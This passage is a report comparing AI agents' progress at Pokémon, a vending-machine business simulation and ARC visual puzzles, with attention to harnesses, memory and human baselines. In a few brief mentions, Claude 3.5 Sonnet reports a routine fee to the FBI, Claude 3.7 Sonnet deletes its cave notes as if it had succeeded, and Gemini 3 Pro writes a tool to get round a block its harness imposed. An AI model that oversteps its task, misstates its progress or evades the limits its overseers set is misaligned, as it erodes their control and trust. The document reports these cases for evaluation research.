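# How quickly AI agents stopped failing at Pokémon, shop-keeping and visual puzzles, 2024 to 2026

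## The three failures and what it means for one to close

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. Developers test them on exams and as agents, which take many actions towards a goal instead of answering one question. In 2024 and 2025, the same models performed very differently on the two kinds of test.

Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025), the post in which the AI company introduced its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gives a score of 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The same post offers as good news that the model had won three badges in Pokémon Red, a children's game from 1996 with eight badges to win. An older Claude had never got out of the house where the story begins. (The exam score needs a footnote of its own: Anthropic reached it with computing equal to 256 separate attempts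 per question, a method that the released product did not offer.)

Mt. Moon is a cave near the start of Pokémon Red. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on its third public attempt, escaped the cave by letting its whole team faint, which sends the player back to a healing centre. The model then deleted its notes on the cave as though it had crossed it. Coombes reported in *Claude AI has been continously playing Pokémon Red for over a month* that the model was still in the cave more than a month into the livestream.

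The second failure comes from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which simulates a vending-machine business to test whether models can keep doing an easy job for a long time. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to stock goods that had not arrived yet, announced that the business was closed, and then reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Waiting for the delivery email would have solved the problem. Anthropic reported that a real shop in its San Francisco office, run by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also lost money.

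The third failure was on visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with a "before" and an "after" in each pair, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the solver has to cut out the framed area, resize the coloured shapes and fit each into the hole of the same outline. For *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved. In May 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.9% on them and OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0%.

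### One step of a Pokémon run

David Hershey, who leads Anthropic's Pokémon project, had to wrap Claude in software called a harness before it could play. The harness takes a screenshot of the game and also reads some facts straight from the game's memory, because the model often misreads pixel art. It sends both to the model, along with the model's notes and a record of recent events. The model then writes a paragraph of reasoning. In one example that Engadget printed, it had met a wild Zubat on the way to a spot on the map and chose to flee to save resources. Next, the model calls a tool, which is a command the harness can carry out, and the harness presses the button. Sometimes the model calls another tool to add a line to its notes. The harness then takes a new screenshot and the process repeats.

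One such cycle is a step. A step may hold a single button press or several, and between them the model receives nothing, so it gets no sign that its character is walking into a tree until the next screenshot. Step counts from two projects are therefore not in the same unit. The agent is the model at work inside this loop. The harness in Hershey's project is fairly plain, though in early 2025 it already included a route-finder and a second model that checked Claude's notes for mistakes. Other projects give more help, such as a map of the places the agent has explored. (Many papers call the harness a "scaffold".)

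A model's context window is the amount of text and images it can take into account at once. A Pokémon run produces many times more than fits. When the window fills, the harness asks for a summary and replaces the long history with it, a step called compaction. Whatever the summary leaves out is lost unless the model wrote it in its notes, because the model does not change while it plays. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, an analysis of a later Claude's run, compares this to a person with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories and relies on written reminders. One false note could delay that model by days. The deleted notes on Mt. Moon show the same weakness in an earlier model.

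Early evidence suggests that a bigger context window alone would not have fixed all these failures. Backlund and Petersson gave their agents the latest 30,000 tokens of history (a token is a word or a piece of one). Across nine models, the day the window filled up correlated only weakly (0.167) with the day the vending machine stopped selling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window was full. When they varied the window for a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, the agents with larger windows did worse. The data are thin, with nine models and five runs each. Still, the typical collapse began when an agent misread a delivery date and then spent a long time on the wrong problem, and a larger window does not obviously help with that.

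### When a gap counts as closed

Closure is the movement of a model's result from its early failure towards a stated human result, called the human reference level. The human result must be stated because choosing a different person can change whether the gap counts as closed.

*SpeedrunBench* (2026) tested how quickly newer models earn the first badge in Pokémon Blue, the twin of Pokémon Red. Claude Opus 5 took 160,021 frames of game time, GPT-5.6 Sol 283,474 and Grok 4.6 477,140. If the reference is a person who gets the badge, all three models have closed the gap and are level with each other. If it is the human world record of about 40,435 frames, Opus 5 took about four times as long and Grok 4.6 nearly twelve times. The score also depends on the formula. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which describes a newer set of interactive puzzles, divides the human's number of actions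 by the model's and squares the result. Applied to the frame counts for Opus 5 and the world record, that formula gives a finished task about 6%. The Foundation uses an easier human baseline, roughly the better half of those who completed the level, but the example shows how much the choice of reference and formula can change a score when the play is the same.

Only one human tried the vending simulation, finishing with $844.05 after five hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,217.93, so there was never a gap to close on the mean. But its worst run ended at $476, below the $500 it started with. The model's failure was unreliability, which can be measured only by looking at the bad runs.

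The human level on the grid puzzles depends on how it is measured. At least two people solved each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, which is the basis for the claim that humans can do 100%, but no one person solved them all. Chollet and colleagues found that 75% of human attempts succeeded when they averaged by puzzle, and 66% when they counted every attempted test grid. A model that scored 70% would be above one of these averages, below the other and far below the panel's 100%. For the older ARC-AGI-1, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives scores of 97% and 98% on the private puzzles, but these come from only two people, a small sample for setting a human level.

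### Four sources of a better result

A later run may beat an earlier one because the model is better, the harness is better, the model gets more compute per attempt, or it has more prior knowledge of the task. In most headline comparisons, at least two of these differ.

The clearest way to measure how much the model contributes is to change the model and keep the harness the same. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports such a comparison on coding tests, where the score in one harness rose from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% with Claude Opus 4. So better models do improve results, and by a lot when the models are a generation or more apart.

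When models are similarly strong, the harness can affect scores more than the choice of model does. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite SWE-bench Pro, a test of long software repairs. Six leading models scored within 4.9 percentage points of one another on it when they shared a harness, but moving one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, to a different harness raised its score from 45.9% to 55.4%. They argue from cases like this that the harness often affects results on long tasks more than the choice among top models does. They say their claim would be refuted if an experiment varied both and found that the models accounted for more of the variation.

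*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) comes close to that experiment. It ran three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The model explained 2.7% of the variance in success and the harness 0.3%, while the difficulty of the individual task explained 32%. The harness did affect token use, with Kimi K3 using twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another. These results don't refute the thesis in general, since all three were general coding harnesses. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well different harnesses agree in their ranking of the same models. Agreement ranged from 0.151 on a web-browsing test to 0.852 on a test of reproducing research. The harness's effect seems to depend on the test, so someone has to check Pokémon, vending machines and puzzles separately.

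Puzzles give the most extreme case. In *ARC-AGI-3*, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game when given a harness that researchers designed around a few of the public games. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness, which supplied a strategy that only suited the first game. In Pokémon, a map that fills in as the agent explores similarly helps models that cannot navigate by sight.

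A model can use more computing on a task by reasoning for longer before it answers, or by making many attempts and letting some rule pick the best. In late 2024 a preview of o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $200 a puzzle and 88% at an estimated $20,000. A result like that shows that the model can solve the puzzle at some price, and prices can fall, but it is little evidence that anyone would pay for the work.

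Prior knowledge is the hardest of the four to remove. The internet is full of Pokémon guides, and even the early models could name the gym leaders in order. This knowledge helped less than one might expect, because a model that cannot recognise a door gains little from having read where it leads. Prior knowledge is a greater concern with the grid puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation found that Google's Gemini 3 used the standard number code for the puzzle colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 includes a correction stating that the company had trained the model on the public test puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 as well as the public training puzzles. The reported scores came from a separate set that was not in the training data, but the model had still practised on the same kind of puzzle, which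 a test of new problems is supposed to exclude.

### Engineering gap or persistent limit

One way to read the three failures is as engineering gaps, which ordinary model releases, better tools or more computing power can close without a new kind of method. Anthropic took this view of its own loss-making shop. It thought many of the mistakes very likely came from missing prompts and business tools, and that general progress in models would deal with others. Hershey took a similar view of Pokémon in 2025, when he allowed that Claude might need only a few more small skills to finish the game.

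On the other reading, the failures were symptoms of a weakness that survives successive releases and returns when the task changes. *ARC-AGI-3* argues a version of this view, claiming that today's reasoning models automate a field when the training data cover it well and answers can be checked exactly. Outside such fields, in its account, the models adapt poorly, whereas people can reason about things they have never met. This is an inference from where models have succeeded so far, and no experiment has isolated the effect of these conditions. Both camps also have a stake in the answer, since Anthropic sells the models and the ARC Prize Foundation builds tests to expose what models lack.

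If the failures are engineering gaps, results should improve with each ordinary release, later models should need fewer aids, and the gains should carry over to unfamiliar variants, such as a different game or puzzles of a new design. If the failures are persistent limits, new models should stall where the old ones did, improve only with added maps and hints, or do well on the familiar task but fail when it changes.

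The evidence is harder to interpret than this suggests, partly because an aid that starts outside a model can later be built into it. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, began as a prompting technique, and OpenAI later built the idea into its o1 model. It is unclear whether a model that no longer needs the outside aid has overcome its limit or now contains the aid. The distinction may not matter much for a forecast, provided the built-in version works on tasks nobody prepared it for, which is why the unfamiliar variant is the most informative of the tests.

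The other is the phrase "a new kind of method". Between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, but the best scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed around 34%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these puzzles, attributes the later jump to a shift towards using computation at the time of answering. Someone who argues that the limits persist can fairly count that as a new method and say that the old limit was real. But o3 already reasoned this way when it failed at ARC-AGI-2, as did Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it failed in Mt. Moon, so any change in those two gaps since then came after the shift.

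Researchers also disagree about whether models depend less on the harness as they improve. In the survey of agent design, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's coding scores varied by 20 points depending on the harness, while those of Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 varied by less than five. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted the same narrowing on a test of everyday assistant tasks but did not find it. The choice of harness changed a single model's score by up to 28 points, and at the harder level the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from a structured harness. The engineering reading is compatible with models doing better when they have good tools, but it would be hard to defend if each new model needed new tools for each new task.

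Forecasters care about these failures because their estimates for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as industrialisation did, depend on whether models can work for long stretches without being rescued. Models had already reached expert-level exam scores by early 2025, but Backlund and Petersson observed that nobody had the digital co-workers that seemed likely to follow. They cite a guess by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that models lacked coherence over long tasks. If ordinary releases bring that coherence, forecasters can measure the rate of improvement and extrapolate from it, though the trend may not hold. If it takes an idea that nobody has had yet, extrapolation is the wrong method, and the forecast has to include a wait of unknown length.

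## Claude's public attempts at Pokémon Red

Hershey began streaming Claude's attempts at Pokémon Red on Twitch in February 2025, and since then he has usually given each new model one long public run. Viewers kept notes on where each model got stuck and for how many steps, so the record of this failure is unusually detailed. But the evidence is observational, since Hershey changed parts of the harness between models, reset the game when a better model came out, and hardly ever repeated a run.

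To finish the game, a player has to win eight badges from gym leaders, cross a cave called Victory Road, then beat four strong trainers and a champion. The player can reach many places only after finding a certain item or teaching a Pokémon a certain move, such as Cut to clear small trees, Surf to cross water or Strength to push boulders.

### Stuck at three badges

Hershey started the project in mid-2024, around the time Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. His day job was helping customers build agents, and he wanted to see how Claude handled a very long task. He told Engadget that it was a big deal then when Claude left the house and found Professor Oak, the character who gives the player a first Pokémon. Getting that far took him many hours of tinkering. He tried again that autumn with an upgraded version of the model.

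Accounts differ on how far Claude 3.5 Sonnet got. Futurism reported that it had stalled in Pallet Town, where the game starts. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), a guide for developers, puts it in the second town after 14,000 steps. Both could be true, since two versions of the model had the same name. According to the guide, the model had filled 31 files with notes in that run, mostly on things that characters had told it, and two of the files covered the same facts about caterpillar Pokémon.

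Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better, earning three badges after about 35,000 actions in Anthropic's own test. A viewer's post from March 2025, *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, estimated that this amounted to roughly 140 hours of play, based on the stream, where Claude took about 12,000 actions in 48 hours. The post compared this with the 26 hours a person takes to finish the whole game, and called Claude worse than a six-year-old.

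Commenters on the post disputed both human figures. The 26 hours come from a website where players log their times, which leaves out everyone who gave up. One commenter remembered getting stuck in the first room at the age of eight or nine, because the way out is to stand on a carpet and press down. An older Claude had failed in the same house. Nobody seems to have measured how a child does at the game, so "worse than a child" was an impression, though the author reasonably replied that a child who tried for as long as Claude did would have got much further.

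The public runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed in different ways. By the end of the first, Claude's notes were almost entirely false and it was searching the southern wall of one city over and over. The second took 78 hours to get through Mt. Moon and stopped at about 35,000 actions because Claude never worked out that it had to talk to a character called Bill. In the third, Claude's background knowledge seems to have made things worse. It correctly recalled that Route 4 leads to the next city, but the game uses that name for the road on both sides of the mountain, so Claude kept leaving the cave to look for a way round that did not exist. According to a commenter, it crossed the mountain only after the harness's critic, a second copy of Claude, pointed out that it was repeating itself.

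The fourth run went further. *What will happen during the fourth run of Claude Plays Pokemon?*, a set of bets on the stream, records that Claude got through Mt. Moon in under 72 hours, entered the next big cave before step 40,000 and reached Lavender Town before step 55,000. A public run with this model still ended with only three badges after more than 200,000 actions.

Anthropic then released Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, and none of them got further in the story. They kept getting stuck at the gym of Erika, the fourth leader, which stands behind a tree the player has to cut down, and in the Team Rocket Hideout, a maze where arrow tiles send the player spinning across the floor. Anthropic had promoted Opus 4's better memory with a navigation guide the model wrote for itself while playing, but Opus 4 also finished with three badges. A commenter on the March post thought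 Sonnet 4.5 was doing worse than Opus 4.1.

Over time, these models took fewer steps to reach the point where they got stuck, but their badge count stayed flat across five models from February to the autumn of 2025. Anyone who tracked only badges could reasonably have called this a persistent limit.

| Model | Furthest point | Steps | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Second town, in private trials | 14,000 | 2024 |
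| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Three badges | About 35,000 in Anthropic's test; over 200,000 in a public run | From February 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 | No further in the story than Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No comparable count | May to autumn 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Eight badges, stuck in Victory Road | About 230,000 | November 2025 to February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Stuck in Victory Road | About 30,000 to reach it, then months inside | From February 2026 |
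| Claude Opus 4.7 | Finished the game | No reliable count | Won in May 2026 |

The last row has no step count because the one published figure looks wrong. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a review of forecasts made that January, says that Opus 4.7 won in about 112,000 steps over multiple months. But the model came out in April and won in May, so the run could hardly have lasted multiple months. Opus 4.5 also spent 112,000 steps in a single building, so the figure may well come from that run.

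### Opus 4.5, obstacle by obstacle

After a plateau, Claude's play improved with Opus 4.5, which got through Mt. Moon in about 1,000 steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet once spent 78 hours there, or nearly 20,000 steps at the stream's pace in early 2025. Viewers began to wonder whether Anthropic had fixed all the problems with Claude's play.

Claude then reached Erika's gym and spent about 8,000 steps, or four days, walking around the building. It correctly identified that the way in involved the move Cut, but tried to cut through the roof. It left to do the Team Rocket Hideout first, where it spent another 9,000 steps stuck at one spot. The lift it was looking for was to the right, but the only useful arrow tiles were to the left. Claude stood there dozens of times and detected the tiles fewer than five times. When it returned to the gym, it found the tree it had to cut almost immediately. These two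 problems account for some 17,000 of the roughly 29,000 steps it took before entering Silph Co.

In Silph Co., an office tower, the player needs a key card that is lying on the floor. Opus 4.5 somehow treated items on the ground as worthless. The harness attached a small text label to such items, but when Claude noticed the card's label at all, it often mistook the card for an unimportant character. It searched the tower's floors repeatedly for weeks and eventually picked up the card, for no reason viewers could identify. The tower took a little over 50,000 steps, far more than all of the game before it.

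Claude Opus 4.5 got through the next obstacle, a large park called the Safari Zone, in about 8,000 steps, although viewers had expected it to be harder than the last one. The park is easier for a player who searches everywhere and records where it has looked, which Opus 4.5 had become good at. It left behind the gold teeth that the player trades for Strength, but when it realised the mistake much later, it used its notes to go straight back to them.

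In the Cinnabar Mansion, the same note-taking hurt Claude's progress. The player has to work out which barriers each switch opens and closes. Claude kept writing down wrong conclusions and acting on them, and it took 112,000 steps to find the key it needed.

By February 2026 the run had reached about 230,000 steps, and Claude had won eight badges and was stuck in Victory Road. It had spent about 70% of those steps on the tower and the mansion. Opus 4.5 got through most of the game fairly quickly, so an average speed for the whole run would mainly reflect how long it needed at the two places that suited it least.

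Persistence explains only part of Opus 4.5's progress, although a viewer who wrote about the run in early 2026 gave it most of the credit. People watching had repeatedly declared the run dead and asked Hershey to step in, but Claude kept stumbling into the solution, as it did with the key card. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, took more than 200,000 actions without getting a fourth badge, so the improvement must also have come from the model itself or from changes to the harness.

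### The boulders in Victory Road

Victory Road is a cave with several boulder puzzles. To solve one, the player needs a Pokémon that knows Strength. The player must then find the switch, a floor tile with a circular mark that may be some distance from the boulder, and plan a route to it. The player can push the boulder one tile at a time but cannot pull it, so to move it left, the player has to stand on its right. A boulder pushed into a corner is stuck until the player leaves and comes back, which resets the puzzle. When the boulder lands on the switch, a barrier opens elsewhere in the cave and the player can go on to the next puzzle. Wild Pokémon interrupt the player every few steps.

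Each battle that interrupts an agent like Claude also takes up space in its context window, so an unlucky series of battles can push out its plan when it is only halfway through moving the boulder.

Opus 4.5 made little progress in Victory Road before Hershey reset the game for Opus 4.6, which got there in about 30,000 steps, compared with the 200,000 or more that Opus 4.5 had needed. Opus 4.6 solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach. The later puzzles have more tiles to try, so this worked less and less well. Claude began to question in its reasoning whether there was a switch at all, and it stayed in the cave for months.

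Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road about seven times as fast as Opus 4.5 but got just as stuck there. Both can happen even if a model improves by the same factor at every obstacle. Suppose an agent has some chance *p* of getting past an obstacle on each step, so that it needs 1/*p* steps on average. If a new model raises *p* from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500 at ten ordinary obstacles, it saves about 5,000 steps and viewers see a much faster run. If it also doubles *p* at an obstacle where the chance was one in a million, it still needs half a million steps on average, and viewers see no change. How far a model gets depends on what it does worst, so a faster run, which mostly reflects what the model can already do, may still end in the same place.

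How long a model has been stuck is therefore also a poor guide to how much it must improve to get out. Opus 4.7 crossed the cave a few months after Opus 4.5 first entered it.

### Sight, memory or strategy

Viewers who followed the stream agreed that the switches had stopped Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but they disagreed about why. Two long-time viewers published an account after the win that attributed the failures to poor vision. They wrote that the older models could not see the switch in the pixelated graphics, but Opus 4.7 could, and that this happened to be the improvement it needed to finish the game.

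Another viewer replied that Opus 4.6 had seen the tile, and that Opus 4.5 probably had too. In its written reasoning, the model noted that one tile looked different. Often it guessed that the tile was an item, which it tended to ignore, or floor decoration. Now and then it correctly guessed that the tile was a switch and pushed the boulder there on purpose. The viewer recalled that Claude had once written down what a switch looks like, and that the note helped with later puzzles until Claude deleted it while tidying its files.

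If this is right, better visual memory and better strategy would have helped Claude more than better eyesight. By this stage of the game, a child knows what an item looks like and can rule it out at a glance, but Claude treated each object almost as if it had never seen it before. A good strategy for finding where to push a boulder is to look for the tile that looks different before moving anything. Opus 4.6 sometimes proposed this, then noticed a ladder and went back to pushing boulders at random.

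Some of the earlier episodes support the second viewer. At Erika's gym, Opus 4.5 walked past the tree while looking for an open path, then noticed it minutes later on the way back, after giving up the search. The image was equally sharp both times. In Silph Co., Claude ignored the card even though the harness supplied a text label. These failures seem to come more from what the model attended to than from what it could make out.

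On the other hand, the eyesight account better explains the timing. Anthropic advertised improved vision in Opus 4.7, and that model could identify the switches without zooming in. The commenter was also working from memory, writing "IIRC" ("if I recall correctly") more than once. A model that writes "this tile looks different" may also see much less than a person would.

Opus 4.7's play suggests that poor sight was only part of the problem. In one puzzle, its notes and saved screenshots both showed a switch to the left, but it still took nearly a day to conclude that it should keep pushing the boulder left. Giving Opus 4.6 a text label on every switch, and no other help, could settle the question, but nobody seems to have tried it. If Opus 4.6 then crossed the cave quickly, the problem was sight.

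The answer affects how much we can conclude from the win. Developers know how to improve a model's vision, and ordinary releases have been doing so. A harness can supply some visual memory by storing images. A habit of looking for the goal before acting is harder to add from outside, and a model without it would get stuck again in some other game, even if it saw the screen clearly.

### What else changed for Opus 4.7

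Hershey gave Opus 4.7 two new tools, one to enlarge a chosen region of the screen and one to save screenshots, or parts of them, to look at later. Viewers thought neither tool had decided the outcome. Claude could see the switches without enlarging them and rarely used the zoom in the hardest parts, although it did help with the direction of the arrows in the Team Rocket Hideout. The saved pictures helped occasionally, for instance when Claude used one to correct itself about which building in a city was the healing centre. But they are a form of visual memory, one of the things Opus 4.6 may have lacked, so it would be rash to rule out their effect on the outcome.

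A third change affects the step counts. Opus 4.7 could queue longer sequences of button presses in one step, and could press the confirm button several times in a row in menus and conversations. One viewer suspected that it needed more presses than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress, and looked efficient only because steps were counted instead of presses. The change may also have helped Claude win, because running away from a wild Pokémon now took fewer steps and left more of the context window for the boulder puzzles.

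Opus 4.5 had also benefited from changes. Levine posted an extract from the project's change log, which shows that for this model Hershey marked the arrow tiles as impassable for the route-finder, so that an automatic route would not cross one by accident. He also delayed the screenshot until the player had stopped spinning. Both changes made the Team Rocket Hideout easier, one of the two places where every model since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had got stuck, so getting through it was not entirely due to the model. Erika's gym is better evidence of the model's own ability, because nothing in the extract would have made the tree easier to find.

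Over the same period, Hershey took other help away. Early runs had a critic, a second copy of Claude that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had needed to get out of Mt. Moon, the first big cave. They also had hints on how to read the graphics, a prompt with more general advice, and limits on memory files and button presses to prevent mistakes. Hershey had removed all of these by the time of Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 won without the critic, which is hard to explain unless the model itself had improved.

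Anthropic's reason for removing such aids, given in the guide for developers, is that a harness contains assumptions about what a model cannot do, and these go out of date. In another long-running agent, for example, Anthropic had added a routine that cleared the context window because Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early when the window was nearly full. Opus 4.5 did not do this, so the routine became a burden. If the same holds for Pokémon, the number of aids does not show how strong a harness is. A limit on button presses may protect a model that plans badly but slow down one that plans well.

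Running the old models again in the new harness would be the obvious check. Readers of the account of the win twice asked for this, and its author answered that the game was too long and expensive for rigorous testing. Nobody knows how Opus 4.6 would have done with the new tools. Another anonymous viewer ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 in a basic version of Hershey's harness, but the resulting *Research Notes* compare rival models from one period, so they don't show how an old Claude would do with new tools.

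### One run per model

Luck may also have helped Opus 4.7. A move called Dig lets the player leave a cave at once, and earlier Claudes tended to use it when they were stuck, which lost them their progress. When Opus 4.7 found the item that teaches Dig, none of its Pokémon could learn the move, and it later discarded the item to make room. One viewer thought this was significant because Dig had been a disaster for every earlier Claude. Another thought Dig would only have slowed Opus 4.7 down, since its notes were good enough for it to solve the same boulder puzzles again whenever it had to. Opus 4.7 did solve them again several times, though it didn't need to.

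With one run per model, it is impossible to say how often Opus 4.7 would win. Claude 3.7 Sonnet crossed Mt. Moon in several public runs, which gives some idea of how much luck can matter. It took 78 hours in one, just under 70 in another and less than 72 in a third, even though Hershey had rebuilt its memory system after the first. Opus 4.5 needed about 1,000 steps, or roughly four hours at the old pace. The gap between the two models is far larger than the spread between Sonnet's runs, so chance is a poor explanation for the improvement. The same check isn't possible for Victory Road, where Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had one run each.

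Anthropic could also, in principle, have trained Claude specifically to play the game. *Claude plays Pokemon*, a technical look at the early harness, says that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was never explicitly trained to do so. Readers of the account of the win wondered whether Opus 4.7 had been, given the stream's publicity. The author thought it unlikely, because Anthropic could have done it a year earlier and the improvement looked similar in kind to previous ones. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on a guess about Anthropic's motives.

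The models' notes are some of the best evidence of gradual change. After the same number of steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 31 files and was in the second town, while Opus 4.6 had three badges and ten files sorted into folders. One of Opus 4.6's files held lessons from its own failures, such as a warning that the bag holds only 20 items and a record of a wall it had tested and found solid. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had inched along solid walls looking for exits, so a note like that saves many steps if the model reads it. Anthropic picked this example to make a point about its product, but viewers with no such interest described the same trend, with each new model reading its notes more often and noticing sooner when it was going in circles.

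Opus 4.7 seemed better than earlier Claude models at some things, but not everything. It had learned that trainers challenge anyone who walks in front of them, and it was the first Claude model that could avoid the ones on screen. After losing a close final battle, it bought healing items and used them on the next attempt. But it also gave up quickly on a cave it could have finished. At one point it left a dark tunnel to get a move that lights it up, although the harness already highlighted the tiles it could walk on. One viewer thought this readiness to do something else helped within puzzles but wasted time elsewhere.

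According to the account of the win, Opus 4.7 was smarter than its predecessors, though not by a big leap, and improvements had accumulated until they were enough to win. *On getting unstuck*, an essay from the same month, likewise finds no clear moment when Claude went from hopeless to competent, and attributes the progress to a mixture of better tools and a model that was better at managing its tasks. The essay is not independent confirmation, because its author learned of the win from the first account and asked Opus 4.7 for a list of the times Claude had got stuck.

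The step counts within the runs fit this verdict better than the badge counts do. Claude made no progress in badges for most of 2025 and then won five in a single run, but throughout that period it was taking fewer steps to reach the same places.

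## Pokémon runs that help separate the model from its aids

Claude's stream can't show how much of the progress came from the model and how much from the harness. Other people ran rival models through Pokémon over the same period, and a few changed only the model or removed nearly all of the aids.

### Gemini's two wins at Pokémon Blue

Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no ties to Google, began streaming Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempt at Pokémon Blue on 28 March 2025. Gemini became champion on 2 May, a year before any Claude model finished Pokémon Red. The run took about 106,500 actions and 816 hours, or 813 hours in Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). A second run, which began on 22 May, took 36,801 actions and 406 hours.

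It would be easy to conclude that the model had become twice as good. But the first run used a March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and the second used a May version, and Zhang had built much of the harness while the first run was in progress. His page about the project, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), lists what the harness supplied by the second run:

- a screenshot with a grid drawn over it, plus the player's position, team and map details from the game's memory
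- a text map that filled in as Gemini explored
- a second copy of Gemini that planned routes through mazes
- another copy that worked out the boulder puzzles in Victory Road
- a critic, also Gemini, that reviewed the last 100 actions every 25 turns and suggested what to do next
- compaction of the message history about every 100 actions

The route planner arrived on 14 April, more than two weeks into the first run, and got Gemini through the Team Rocket Hideout maze that held up many Claude models. The second run had both the planner and the boulder helper from the start, so it would probably have been faster even with the March model. Zhang also intervened in the first run by telling Gemini that, because of a bug in the game, it had to talk to one character twice to get a key. For the second run, he promised to step in only if a limitation of the system left Gemini completely stuck.

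Nobody ran the March model in the finished harness, so the model's share of the improvement is unknown. Zhang credited the harness when someone on Reddit asked why Gemini had got so much further than Claude: "Better framework, in my opinion." Julian Bradshaw quoted this in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, a comparison of the two projects, and added that without a refined harness, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all struggled to leave the bedroom where the game starts. A commenter pointed out that Claude's navigation tool could only reach places on the screen, while Gemini's could plan a route halfway across a map it had already explored, so Gemini might need only one or two turns for a maze that took Claude all day.

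The harness supplied so much text that Gemini barely needed the image. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025), a commentary on Google's report, quotes its finding that Gemini played about as well without it. These wins are therefore poor evidence that Gemini could see better than Claude. The commentary also quotes a finding that Gemini played worse once its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, because it tended to repeat itself. A larger context window did not help in the early vending-machine results either.

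Gemini still made basic mistakes in the second run. It needed seven attempts to win the final series of battles, and after some defeats it spent many hours solving Victory Road again when it could have flown straight to the end. It also treated the item Full Heal as if it restored health, although it only cures conditions such as poison. Gemini explained this correctly when someone asked it directly.

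### Two Gemini models in one harness

In late 2025 Zhang ran a better comparison, which he described in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*. He started both models at the same time on Pokémon Crystal, in the same harness. Crystal is longer than Red or Blue, with 16 badges across two regions and a hidden final opponent named Red.

Gemini 3 Pro beat everyone, including Red, without losing a battle. It took 17 days and 1.88 billion tokens, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's summary of the race, *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with "Operation Zombie Phoenix"*. Operation Zombie Phoenix was Gemini's plan for the seven-hour final fight. Sergey Diakov, who also wrote about the race, reports that Gemini took about 24,178 turns in total.

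The two accounts differ on how far the loser, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got. Quantum Zeitgeist reports that it had four badges when the race ended, while Diakov reports that it finished the game after about 42,108 turns. Four badges is much more likely. Quantum Zeitgeist also projects how long 2.5 Pro would have needed to finish, which would be pointless if it had finished. 80aj's *AI Agent Showdown* (2025), a short summary, mentions that 2.5 Pro went round in circles at the Olivine Lighthouse, which players usually reach with about four badges. The 42,108 turns may be where 2.5 Pro's line stopped on Zhang's chart.

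Gemini 2.5 Pro was projected to need 69 days and more than 15 billion tokens, so Gemini 3 Pro was about four times as fast in days and used an eighth of the tokens. The more cautious claim in the same account is that it was at least twice as fast. The count of days probably understates the difference, because Gemini 3 Pro lost more time to overloaded servers than 2.5 Pro did. But the projection assumes that 2.5 Pro would have got past every remaining obstacle, and the Claude runs show that such an assumption can be badly wrong in either direction.

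The race is still stronger evidence of a better model than the two Blue runs, since its two models played the same game with the same aids. The shared harness doesn't seem to have been designed to favour the newer model, as Zhang had developed his project around 2.5 Pro. But a better model can get more out of the same harness. This one let a model write its own tools, and when it blocked the long button sequences needed to rename a Pokémon, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a tool that entered them anyway. In the eighth gym, the data from the game's memory did not show which boulders had fallen. Gemini 3 Pro eventually noticed the fallen boulders in the screenshot and broke out of a loop, which suggests it used the picture more than its predecessor had in Pokémon Blue.

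Gemini 3 Pro also kept some old weaknesses. It lost hours by assuming that the in-game radio worked with the left and right buttons, when the radio needed up and down. It often ignored what characters had told it about a puzzle. It would recognise that it should reorder its team but not do so until a battle had begun. Opus 4.5 did similar things in Silph Co. and at Erika's gym, in a different harness, so these habits probably don't come from one developer's choice of tools.

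### Why steps, turns and hours don't convert

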